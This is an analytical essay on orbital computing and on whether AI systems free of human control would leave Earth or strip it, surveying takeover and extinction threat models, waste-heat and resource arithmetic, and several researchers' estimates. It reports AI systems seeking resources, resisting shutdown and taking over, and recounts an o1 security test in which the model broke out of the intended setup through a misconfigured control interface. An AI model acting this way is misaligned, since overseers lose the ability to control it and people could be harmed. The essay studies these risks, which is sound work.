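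Answering questions with a trained model in orbit is much easier than training one there. Starcloud plans a 200-kilowatt satellite with two laser terminals of 25 gigabits a second each, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so one terminal could carry a million of them every second. Nvidia markets its orbital system for this sort of work, and radiation errors matter less in answering questions than in training. So the first large orbital data centres, if anyone builds them, will probably run models trained on the ground.

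Debris is another risk. A collision can produce fragments that hit other satellites and produce more fragments, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. If 1% of a million satellites failed and could no longer steer, that would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects, nearly as many as all the Starlink satellites in orbit today. Below about 600 kilometres, drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings failed satellites down within years. Higher up they can stay for decades or centuries, which is presumably why the FCC held back on approving those orbits. SpaceX has promised to test each satellite at a lower altitude first, and it must report close approaches every six months.

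Debris is much more dangerous to a data centre that has to stay in a crowded orbit for five years than to a rocket bound for the Moon or Mars, which crosses the region in minutes. For that reason, the fear mentioned in Tom's Hardware that debris could trap humanity on Earth for decades seems exaggerated.

Astronomers object that the satellites would be very bright and that their waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes. Environmental groups complain that nobody reviewed the pollution from so many launches and re-entries (Conley, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*). The FCC dismissed the environmental concerns, saying it had no authority over them.

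### Sunlight or protesters?

Companies have several reasons for looking at orbit, and only some of them are resource pull.

A solar panel in orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, mainly because it avoids night, cloud and low sun. That accounts for a factor of roughly six. The rest comes from stronger light. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, compared with about 1,000 on the ground at noon on a clear day. The main attraction of sunlight in orbit is therefore its steadiness, but companies can also get steady power on Earth by buying batteries and extra panels, or by connecting to a grid.

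However, developers in the United States now struggle to find enough electricity and wait a long time for grid connections. Rural communities are fighting to keep data centres out, and many data centres strain local water supplies. WXXI News says orbit has almost unlimited free energy "and no protesters". SpaceX, whose sites near the border of Mississippi and Tennessee face opposition, has advertised the "infinite real estate" of space.

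A smaller reason to put computing in space is that some satellites collect more images than they can send down, so it makes sense to process the data in orbit. This may be the first profitable use, and it is unrelated to energy. The idea of computing in space also attracts investors, and Scripps News reports that it helped drive SpaceX's record stock market debut earlier in 2026.

At today's prices, sunlight can't fully explain why companies want to move computing into orbit. By Google's figures, launching on a Falcon 9 costs 5 to 26 times as much as buying the electricity on the ground. Companies are betting that launches will become much cheaper and that running data centres on the ground will get harder. China builds power plants faster than any other country, and data centres there face little organised protest, yet it put its own computing satellite into orbit in September 2026. This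 suggests that obstacles on the ground aren't the only motive either, although a single satellite could have many purposes, including keeping up with the Americans.

The difference between these motives matters for the separation claim, which is about machines that no longer answer to people. Grid queues, permits and protests exist because people own the land, vote and use the same power lines. Independent machines would have no reason to follow planning rules, so part of what now pushes AI towards space would disappear. The remaining motive would be sunlight, which at present is not a strong enough reason on its own. It could become much stronger if launch became cheap, or if machines needed far more power than Earth's surface could conveniently supply.

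### Up, but not away

People choose where these computers go, and no AI system has decided to move to orbit. What suits SpaceX's shareholders may be a poor guide to what a self-sufficient AI would want. A company and an AI would both have to launch and cool the hardware, so Google's calculations would still be relevant to an AI planning for itself. But an AI might not care about five-year returns or how quickly a customer gets an answer.

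Nobody is proposing to put these data centres far away, partly because their customers would be on Earth. Starmind would process data for these users from as little as 500 kilometres up, which is closer than many of them are to the nearest data centre on the ground. As long as people are the ones paying for AI's output, they will want it produced nearby, because replies from a chatbot at Ceres would take too long for a normal conversation.

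Orbital computing also depends more on Earth than ordinary computing does. The satellites' closure is close to zero. They collect their own energy, but all their parts come from Earth, and nobody can repair a satellite when it fails. Google's test satellite will burn up in the atmosphere within about six years. If launches stopped, most of a network like Starmind would stop working within a decade, while a data centre on the ground could keep running for as long as somebody had spare parts. Lunar factories might change this one day, but no orbital data centre now planned seems to depend on them.

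Meanwhile, companies are adding computing capacity on the ground faster than ever. Google expects to spend $180 to $190 billion on capital investments in 2026, more than six times as much as in 2022, and Suncatcher can be only a tiny part of that. SpaceX's AI division is expanding the ground-based computers used for its Grok model with the same Nvidia hardware it is adapting for its first Starmind satellite (Nvidia). Musk said in Nvidia's December announcement that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space". SpaceX also plans to spend more than $74 billion on two computing centres in Texas and Arizona, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026).

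## Would AI systems leave Earth or use Earth and space together?

At least one company, SpaceX, plans to expand its computing both on the ground and in orbit. AI systems that no longer answered to people might decide differently, because they would have no customers to stay close to. Several writers expect such systems to go where the resources are.

### The case for leaving

Schmidhuber argued in 2017, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, that space will attract most AIs. He wrote that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the biosphere, which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects a few AIs to keep studying living things until they have nothing left to learn. He thinks the others would build self-replicating factories, starting among the asteroids, then remake the Solar System and spread across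 the galaxy in a few hundred thousand years.

The argument doesn't depend on AIs being kind, since an indifferent or hostile AI would want the sunlight too. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies it to the common worry that a capable AI will seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goals. People with this worry tend to assume the resources are Earth's territory, infrastructure and institutions. If an AI could get energy and security elsewhere, it would benefit from fighting people in fewer situations.

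The same paper finds early cooperation most plausible while machines still depend heavily on Earth. Machines would then have one reason for peace at the start, when they need people, and another at the end, when they need nothing that people have. Neither reason would apply in between, when AI systems can run Earth's industry without people but haven't yet built an industry anywhere else. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would be in that position.

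Schmidhuber's own forecast is also less comforting than it sounds. He predicts that factories will transform the Solar System, which includes Earth, and the curiosity that might protect living things lasts only until the AIs have satisfied it.

### Gause's tubes and Bardi's treeline

Bardi wrote his essay "with Claude", an AI model. He expects people and machines to compete for land at first, because crops and solar panels both need sunlight. He thinks this competition will end as the machines move to space, and he uses Gause's work to explain how two species can share a world.

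In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause describes growing *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* in small tubes and feeding them fresh bacteria every day. In the experiment with the least food, *aurelia* alone reached a total volume of 105 units and *caudatum* alone reached 64. When he put them together, both grew for five days. By then they were eating all the food, and *caudatum* began to decline. Gause removed a tenth of the mixture each day to count it, and the faster-growing *aurelia* replaced more of the loss each time, until *caudatum* was gone.

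Neither species drove the other out while there was food to spare. By analogy, unused sunlight in space could delay a contest between humans and machines, but only while some remained unused.

Species can also divide a habitat. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* describes how *Paramecium caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast and left the bacteria to *caudatum*. A later experiment suggests that the green algae living inside *P. bursaria*, which make sugar from light, also helped. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, *P. bursaria* coexisted with two other bacteria-eating microbes only when it had its algae. This private source of energy made coexistence possible, but *P. bursaria* still competed for the shared food. Machines with solar panels in space might likewise go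 on using Earth.

In Bardi's scenario, machines and people would divide the land according to how much sunlight it gets. Solar panels work poorly in rainforests, in monsoon regions and above about 60° latitude, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. Machines would take the deserts and most of space, and perhaps keep some mines on Earth. People would keep the temperate and polar regions, with little left to mine, a smaller population and probably simpler technology.

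Trees still grow in the valley, which is a problem for the comparison. They stop at the treeline because they can't grow above it, while grass can. In Gause's account, too, each species holds the places where it has the advantage. By this analogy, people would be safe only where they outdo machines, so it depends on the same home-advantage claim. Bardi himself thinks AIs are far more efficient and would win any fight.

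His better reason is that machines would have limited minerals and would put their panels in the sunniest places first, which could spare cloudy land for a while. But panels consist mainly of silicon and aluminium, two of the most common elements in Earth's crust, and cloudy Germany has already installed more than 100 gigawatts of them. A panel that takes two years instead of one to generate the energy used to make it can still run for another two decades.

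### An economy that drifts away

A 2025 LessWrong post by mkualquiera, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, reaches the same conclusion from economics. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The post predicts that an ASI's economy would become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, and would come to run on things people don't value. It gives these things nonsense names such as "hyperwaffles" because people couldn't understand them. The ASI would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids, and people would return to farming, crafts and care work. To later generations, it might seem as if ASI had never happened. The post warns that the greatest danger is people trying to force the ASI to stay part of the human economy.

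One commenter asked why humans would survive the period in which the ASI works this out. It might block the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain the computing power it needs to learn how to do without other biospheres. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that it would be best not to build ASI at all. Another critic pointed out that an ASI starting on Earth could get resources there more easily than elsewhere. People's higher ambitions have always required a great deal of farming and strip-mining, and an ASI's might too.

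The author answered that space isn't much harder to reach, and that Earth is only 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass, so people need only make Earth slightly harder to take apart than everything else. The percentage is right but misleading, because nearly all the rest is the Sun. Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner Solar System and has roughly 2,500 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt. Venus is the only other source of solid material near the Sun that is of similar size.

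The post also lists conditions under which separation would fail. The first is that the ASI runs short of resources before it has developed alternatives. Any AI that starts with only Earth's industry will probably meet that condition.

### Why not take both?

The main reply comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An AI could use both Earth and space, just as humans moved into the chimpanzees' forests while keeping the plentiful land they already had. Both species of chimpanzee are now endangered, mostly because people wanted wood and fields and few cared enough about chimpanzees to go without. An AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

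Bardi uses the same animals to make the opposite point. He says chimpanzees and bonobos survive because people have no interest in living in trees in a hot, wet forest. Both descriptions are accurate. The apes have survived where the forest was hard to farm or where somebody protected it, but they have lost most of the rest, even though humans never competed with them to live in the trees.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that an AI is unlikely ever to have enough resources. Most of its goals might be easy to satisfy, but a single goal that isn't would give it a use for everything left over. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend more energy on checking the colour and guarding the car. This prediction seems too strong, because an AI could also have goals that limit how much it takes or that require it to leave other beings some room. But somebody would have to give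 it those goals, and the argument from resources was supposed to work without that.

An AI would also reach Earth's resources first, because its chips, power stations, factories and mines all start on Earth, and any expedition would leave from there. Early on, sending machines away would slow its growth. Suppose machine industry on Earth doubles every year and a trip to the asteroid belt takes four years. By the time a tonne of machines reached the belt, a tonne kept on Earth would have grown to 16. Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) makes the related point that probes travelling to other stars at 1% of the speed of light or less would be worthwhile only if discount rates were low or construction at the destination was fast.

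An AI that wanted to grow as quickly as possible would probably use Earth's best resources first, and expand into space on a large scale once growth on Earth slowed. That would be bad for people even if every machine eventually left.

### A rule for expanding and leaving

A simple rule captures the disagreement. An actor expands to every site where the return exceeds the cost, and abandons a site only when keeping it costs more than it yields. Let v be what a site yields each year, r the yearly cost of running it, and K the cost of building it, spread over a working life of L years. Then:

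build if v > r + K/L

abandon if v < r

Neither condition mentions any other site. Finding a better place therefore doesn't by itself make a good one worth leaving.

An example with round numbers shows how the rule applies to AI computing. The numbers are invented, but those for hardware and power on the ground are close to today's. In this example, chips and other equipment cost $10,000 per kilowatt per year, whether on the ground or in orbit, and power on the ground costs only $1,000. Sunlight in orbit is free, but launch, radiators and failed chips add a cost that falls over time.

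| | Value of a year's computing | Extra cost in orbit | Profit in orbit | Profit on the ground | Where to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch is expensive | $15,000 | $15,000 | −$10,000 | $4,000 | Ground |
| Launch is cheaper | $15,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | Both |
| Launch is very cheap | $15,000 | $500 | $4,500 | $4,000 | Both |
| Computing is plentiful | $10,800 | $500 | $300 | −$200 | Orbit |

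In the third row, orbit has become the better place to build, but building on the ground is still profitable. New construction on Earth stops only in the last row, where there is so much computing in orbit that additional computing is worth less. This is the best economic case for leaving, and it could also apply to an AI with no customers if extra computing did less and less for its goals. Even then, existing sites on Earth would keep running until they wore out, because closing one would save only the $1,000 for power.

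Machines would also leave Earth alone if something they needed both on Earth and in space ran short. If chips are scarce, every chip should go where it yields the most, which in the third row is orbit. The separation claim depends on this comparative advantage, but a self-replicating industry can make more machines instead of choosing where to send the ones it has. This reason for leaving therefore weakens as it becomes easier for machines to copy themselves.

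Under the rule, people also matter only if they can impose a cost, and at present the cost they impose is very small. Generating an average of one kilowatt of solar power takes about 25 square metres of panels. American farmers rent cropland for roughly $400 a hectare a year, so 25 square metres rents for about a dollar a year. Machines earning thousands of dollars per kilowatt could legally outbid farmers for nearly any field.

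### What would make leaving worthwhile

Human resistance is the most obvious way to raise the cost of staying. In the example, resistance would have to cost machines more than $4,000 a year per kilowatt to stop them building on the ground, but more than $14,000 to make them abandon a site they had already paid for, so it would be much easier to keep them out than to remove them. Animals do leave good places to avoid trouble. Macmillan gives the example of African wild dogs, which den where lions are less likely to hear them. But the dogs are weaker than the lions, whereas machines that could defeat people would compare the yearly cost of resistance with the one-off cost of ending it. For an AI that expected to last for centuries, that one-off cost could be very small per year.

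An agreement might achieve the same thing with less effort. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* proposes that each side commit to leaving the other alone. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, points out that constraining a powerful agent is an old problem. The usual solution is to make keeping a promise more profitable than breaking it. People might offer trade, since Bardi suggests that living cells could remain the best source of some organic compounds. They would also have to promise not to build a second superintelligence, which both the separation post and *If Anyone Builds It* describe as a reason for the first one to interfere. Any laboratory on Earth could break that promise, so it would be hard to keep, and the AI would have reason to stay and watch.

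Heat could also push machines off Earth, because the planet can radiate only so much of it. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. Smith works for Blue Origin, which would profit if industry moved to space. The world now uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. At 3% growth, that would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 366 years, and at 15% in about 77. Machines would have to expand elsewhere before then. But chips can run at temperatures that kill people, so heat would become intolerable for humans long before it forced machines to leave.

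Finally, an AI might have goals it couldn't achieve on Earth, such as studying distant stars up close or living as far as possible from anyone who could switch it off. It would then leave even if staying on Earth took fewer resources, though it might still strip much of Earth for materials to build its ships.

### Why activity might stay close together

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that activity will spread out as soon as space becomes affordable. Hanson (2020), in *We Colonize The Sun First*, points out that for centuries businesses have gained a great deal from being near one another, while energy, cooling and raw materials take only a few per cent of income. He expects the economy beyond Earth to stay small as long as that remains true and space is hard on human bodies. Econlib (2008) quotes an earlier comment of his that people will settle Antarctica and the oceans long before space,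 because those places are less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials.

Robots wouldn't have fragile bodies, but they would still benefit from clustering. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) imagines an economy dominated by robots that run computer copies of human brains, and expects most of its activity to crowd into a few dense cities. Hanson thinks robots would move away from Earth mainly because it was running out of a resource. He expects that resource to be energy, since materials can be recycled and energy can't, so the robots would gather near the Sun and bring in material from Mercury.

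Clustering is partly good for people because dense cities leave a lot of land empty. But power for those cities has to be generated somewhere, and strong clustering would keep machines on or around Earth even when other places had far more resources.

Hanson thinks that at recent growth rates Earth won't run short of resources for at least several centuries, but his other work suggests this could happen much sooner. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, notes that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, and that past jumps in growth hint at a future economy that doubles every two weeks. Three centuries of growth at today's pace is 20 doublings, which would take 40 weeks at the faster rate.

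Communication delays give fast minds another reason to stay close. A signal takes about 0.13 seconds to go round the world, which people barely notice. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* suggests that a mind like ours could run a million times faster on suitable hardware. To such a mind, the signal would seem to take a day and a half. Waiting for a reply from the Moon would feel like a month, and from Ceres like 60 to 110 years.

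*The Age of Em*, a summary of Hanson's book on copied brains, says that such brains can meet comfortably only if the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. For minds a thousand times faster than ours, that means staying within about 30 kilometres of each other. Nobody knows whether advanced AIs would need to talk constantly. Mining and refining could tolerate long delays, so a likely result is that AIs would do their thinking in a few tight clusters but mine everywhere, including on Earth.

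### One AI or many

Distance also makes it harder for AIs to act as a single agent. If one AI controlled everything and decided to spare Earth, its decision would stand for as long as it held the same goals. If there were many AIs, Earth would be spared only if every one of them left it alone. Suppose there are 50, and each has a 95% chance of leaving Earth alone, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

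Schmidhuber expects a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, and competition among them would tend to reward growth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argues that as colonists spread between the stars, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever the first colonists wanted. In his 2008 version, each colony grows as fast as it can, sends out "seeds" only when its growth slows, and ignores what happens to the place after they leave. A strong central government could enforce restraint, but only if it acted before the colonists were too far away to reach. Hanson claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. Although the model is about spreading between stars, its colonists use up what is nearby before moving on, as an AI that starts on Earth would.

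Many AIs could also restrain one another. Some might value Earth and defend it, or agree to keep it neutral so that no rival gained from it. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony takes fewer resources to defend than to invade, which would help Earth against machines returning from space. But he also assumes that everyone has nearly the same technology, so the defenders would have to be machines, or people with machines they could trust. Natural selection alone is unlikely to produce such defenders. In Lo and Zhao's model, it favours some degree of alignment with humans, but not necessarily enough to sustain the human population.

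### Would developing space reduce the competition?

The economist Noah Smith suggests speeding up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. This is one of the ways to lower the risk from superintelligent AI that he proposes in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), where he also explains why he isn't very afraid that it will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes the suggestion.

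Under the allocation rule, cheaper access to space moves the example from the table's "ground only" row to its "both" row. It makes orbit more attractive but leaves Earth as attractive as before. It would help while chips or robots were scarce, because some of them would go to orbit instead of to new sites on the ground, and it would give AIs something to accept in exchange for leaving Earth alone. But industry in space could also free AI systems from needing people and give a misaligned AI somewhere to grow that people couldn't reach.

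Smith also suggests letting a fairly smart AI rewrite its own goals until it is content, which would make it "a harmless stoner" with no use for endless land or energy. He points out that as people get richer, they spend more on services and less on goods. The world's total energy use is still rising, however. Like the AI with the red car, a contented AI might still guard its contentment against anyone who could switch it off. Companies will also stop paying for an AI that no longer does any work and replace it with one that still has unmet goals.

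Developing space would help people more if they also made Earth expensive for machines. In the example's third row, a tax of more than $4,000 per kilowatt would stop new building on the ground but leave orbit profitable. Moravec's scheme would tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth for much the same reason. Such a tax works only on owners whom people can force to pay, so people would have to introduce it while machines still needed them.

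## If machines expanded into space, would Earth stay habitable for humans?

People who expect machines to leave Earth alone often point out how small a part of the Solar System it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion in an essay from 2024, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded.)

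### A hole in the shell

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as Earth, a distance d, it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, so its share of the Sun's output is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky imagines machines that enclose the Sun in solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson shell. If they left a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth, they would lose that share of their income. He compares them with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

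Yudkowsky claims only that an AI with no reason to spare humans wouldn't give up even a small amount of resources to do so. He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to spare them. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

If machines built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving a hole to let sunlight reach Earth might not be enough to keep Earth habitable. Collectors must release as much energy as they absorb, mostly as infrared. If the shell lay inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the hole and about as much energy again from the shell's waste heat. Without the hole, Earth would be warm but dark, and crops would fail. To keep Earth habitable, the machines would have to leave the hole and direct their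 waste heat away from Earth.

The argument depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky's evidence includes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program to get a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, started a new copy of the program and made it print the text. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs on hard problems teaches them to persist like this, and that companies won't settle for AIs that don't.

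An AI that persists at a task it was given won't necessarily try to use the whole Sun. How far it goes depends partly on what its training rewarded. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, tends to take longer than necessary to finish games it is sure to win, because its developers trained it to win but not to win quickly. But if there are many AIs, just one that tries to take everything could threaten Earth's habitability.

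### What trade can guarantee

People might hope to buy the sunlight they need from the machines. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, and Yudkowsky illustrates this with two invented countries.

| Hours of work needed for | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
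| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. This saves Freedonia an hour and Sylvania five.

The theorem compares trading with not trading. It takes for granted that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land, and it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes the land for itself. Let S be the value of what machines could make with Earth's sunlight and land, G the value to them of what people would sell them, and C the cost of taking Earth by force. Taking pays better than trading if

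S − C > G.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could itself. If he is right, S exceeds G, and only C protects people. Horses had no such protection, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Most could still pull a plough, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

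A better argument for trade is that fighting is expensive. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and far stronger countries still trade with it instead of invading. Laws and alliances make C large for any country that might attack Costa Rica. AIs that grew up within human legal systems might similarly find it cheaper to get rich inside them, at least until they could agree on a system that excluded people.

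To make deals more attractive to AIs, the philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, suggests training them to be very risk averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on seizing everything. Risk aversion would help most while a takeover might fail, because an AI certain to win would not be gambling.

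### Would slight concern be enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is good reason to expect some AIs to spare people, because doing so would take so few of their resources. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on strangers, and on gods that most of them don't believe in. Christiano expects AI preferences to be as messy as human ones, so he finds it quite plausible that an AI would care at least slightly about the civilisation that built it. He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

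Christiano's argument also weakens the comparison with Arnault. Billions of strangers could ask Arnault for $77, but only one civilisation built the machines, and it would be asking to keep something it already had.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives rough odds that misaligned AIs that had already taken over would have enough motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive. It might be their own, or they might expect a reward from someone else, such as an alien civilisation they expected to meet. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

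After further adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover and from AIs that actively want people dead raises his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25% and the expected death toll to about half of everyone alive. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

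An AI that cared slightly about saving people might still not save them. It might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or it might be racing against other AIs. It might also never get round to it, just as human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities, even those that require few resources.

An AI with only a slight motive to save people could also do so without saving Earth. Greenblatt thinks copying people's minds into computers would take the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Keeping living people in shelters would take more, and preserving Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI that cared only slightly might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. That would be better than extinction, but it would leave people without the planet they would have under the separation claim.

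Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) that the AI would have to care in the right way. Suppose it spent a billionth of its resources on giving free people what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences would also interfere. Even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change us to suit its other preferences.

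They make a similar point about an AI's curiosity, which Schmidhuber expects to protect living things for a while. An AI might satisfy its curiosity without studying people, or it might study a version of humanity that it had altered. Research also seldom requires a whole habitat. A biologist studying frogs, for example, needs only some frogs and perhaps a pond.

Both sides agree that an AI would probably destroy people if it had no concern for them and nobody would reward it for sparing them. They disagree about how often training produces the right sort of slight concern, and nobody knows how to measure that. Today's models learn from human writing and are rewarded for seeming kind, which is some evidence for Christiano's view. But *If Anyone Builds It* warns that kind behaviour during training reveals little about what an AI would do with far more power.

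*John Clark Levin's Shortform* questions the assumption, behind Greenblatt's estimates, that people might die as bystanders while industry grew around them. Levin thinks people would fight back unless the AIs took away all their power almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with less chance of anything in between.

### How the price changes

The $77 comparison applies to a finished shell, but when machines start out, Earth is nearly all they have. Suppose their collectors in space catch N times as much sunlight as Earth does, and all sunlight is equally useful to them. If they leave Earth's share to people, they give up 1/(N + 1) of the total.

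| Sunlight the machines collect in space | Share they give up by sparing Earth |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| As much as Earth receives | 50% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |
| A million times as much | 0.0001% |
| All of the Sun's remaining output | 0.000000045% |

Going from the second row to the last takes 31 doublings, or 31 years if the collectors double every year. People would first have to survive the early years, when keeping Earth habitable would take a much larger share of the machines' energy than it would later.

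Christiano and Greenblatt measure what an AI would lose by sparing people as a delay in its industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. For an AI planning over ten billion years, a month is about one part in a hundred billion, so by this measure it would lose very little by sparing people, even at the start.

A month matters much more to an AI with rivals. If industry doubles every T months, an AI that pauses for d months falls behind a rival that doesn't by a factor of

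2^(d/T).

An industry that paused for a month would be about 6% smaller than a rival that kept growing if both normally doubled in size every year, and half the size if they doubled every month. If they doubled every two weeks, the rate Hanson has suggested for a future economy, it would be less than a quarter of the size. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for a takeover to end in human extinction.

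Machines might also want things other than sunlight. An AI that wanted rock and metal would give up a lot by sparing Earth, and that would remain true for a long time. But machines wouldn't need Earth's rock to collect sunlight. Collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre could enclose the Sun at Earth's distance using about 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms of material, less than the mass of Mercury. Taking Earth apart would also use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week. Only an enormous industry could do that, so Earth's surface and climate would be in danger before the planet itself was.

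### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 240 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface. One per cent of that is 1,220 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. That may sound like a lot of industry, but

20 × 2⁶ = 1,280

so energy use would need to double only six times.

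Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 3.9 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, according to the best estimate. If waste heat causes about as much warming per watt, 2.4 watts per square metre of it would add nearly 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
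|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 2°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 4°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 15°C |

The last two rows are very rough, because nobody has seen the modern climate respond to anything that large. The oceans would delay the warming. At 10 watts per square metre, the top hundred metres of the ocean would warm by about one degree a year at first if all the heat stayed there. Even so, it would take only two or three doublings to go from warming that people could probably live with to warming that would make much of the planet too hot for human bodies.

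At 2% growth a year, six doublings take about 210 years. If electricity use grew by 15% a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could cause, electricity alone would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 42 years. If machine industry started with the 0.1 terawatts or less that data centres use now and doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 14 years.

Solar panels on the ground add heat only if they reflect less light than whatever they cover, because the ground would have turned most of that sunlight into heat anyway. A panel reflects perhaps 10% of sunlight, while pale desert sand reflects about 35%. A panel on sand therefore absorbs about 25% more of the incoming sunlight than the sand would, which is slightly more than the roughly 20% it turns into electricity. So in the deserts where Bardi expects machines to put their panels, solar power would add at least as much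 heat as the electricity it supplied. Over dark forest or open sea, it would add almost none.

Solar power takes land instead. At 25 square metres per kilowatt, 1,220 terawatts would need about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa. To generate that much power on Earth, machines would have to heat the planet, cover a large part of it with panels, or do some of both.

Factories in space would hardly warm Earth unless they sent power down to it, so people have a good reason to want heavy industry to move there. But the move itself would produce heat. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. At 10% efficiency, launching about 60 billion tonnes a year would use 1,220 terawatts, much of which could become heat on Earth. Humanity already extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, so an AI that used Earth as its main quarry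 could launch that much.

Warming of this kind would be easy to notice. If Levin is right that people would fight back, the warming would probably start a conflict well before the heat killed most of them.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, thinks machines would make Earth uninhabitable even if somebody had built them to be kind. Remmelt Ellen explains his argument, called substrate-needs convergence, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. It applies to AI that can maintain itself without people, and goes roughly like this:

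1. The AI's parts wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that replace them.
2. Those parts vary, and they have different side effects on their surroundings.
3. Parts whose side effects improve conditions for parts like themselves last longer and get copied more often, so they become more common.
4. Machines need different conditions from people, so these side effects gradually push Earth outside the range in which people can live.
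5. No control system can prevent this. If it removes parts whose harmful effects it can detect, the ones it can't detect will spread.

Landry estimates that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

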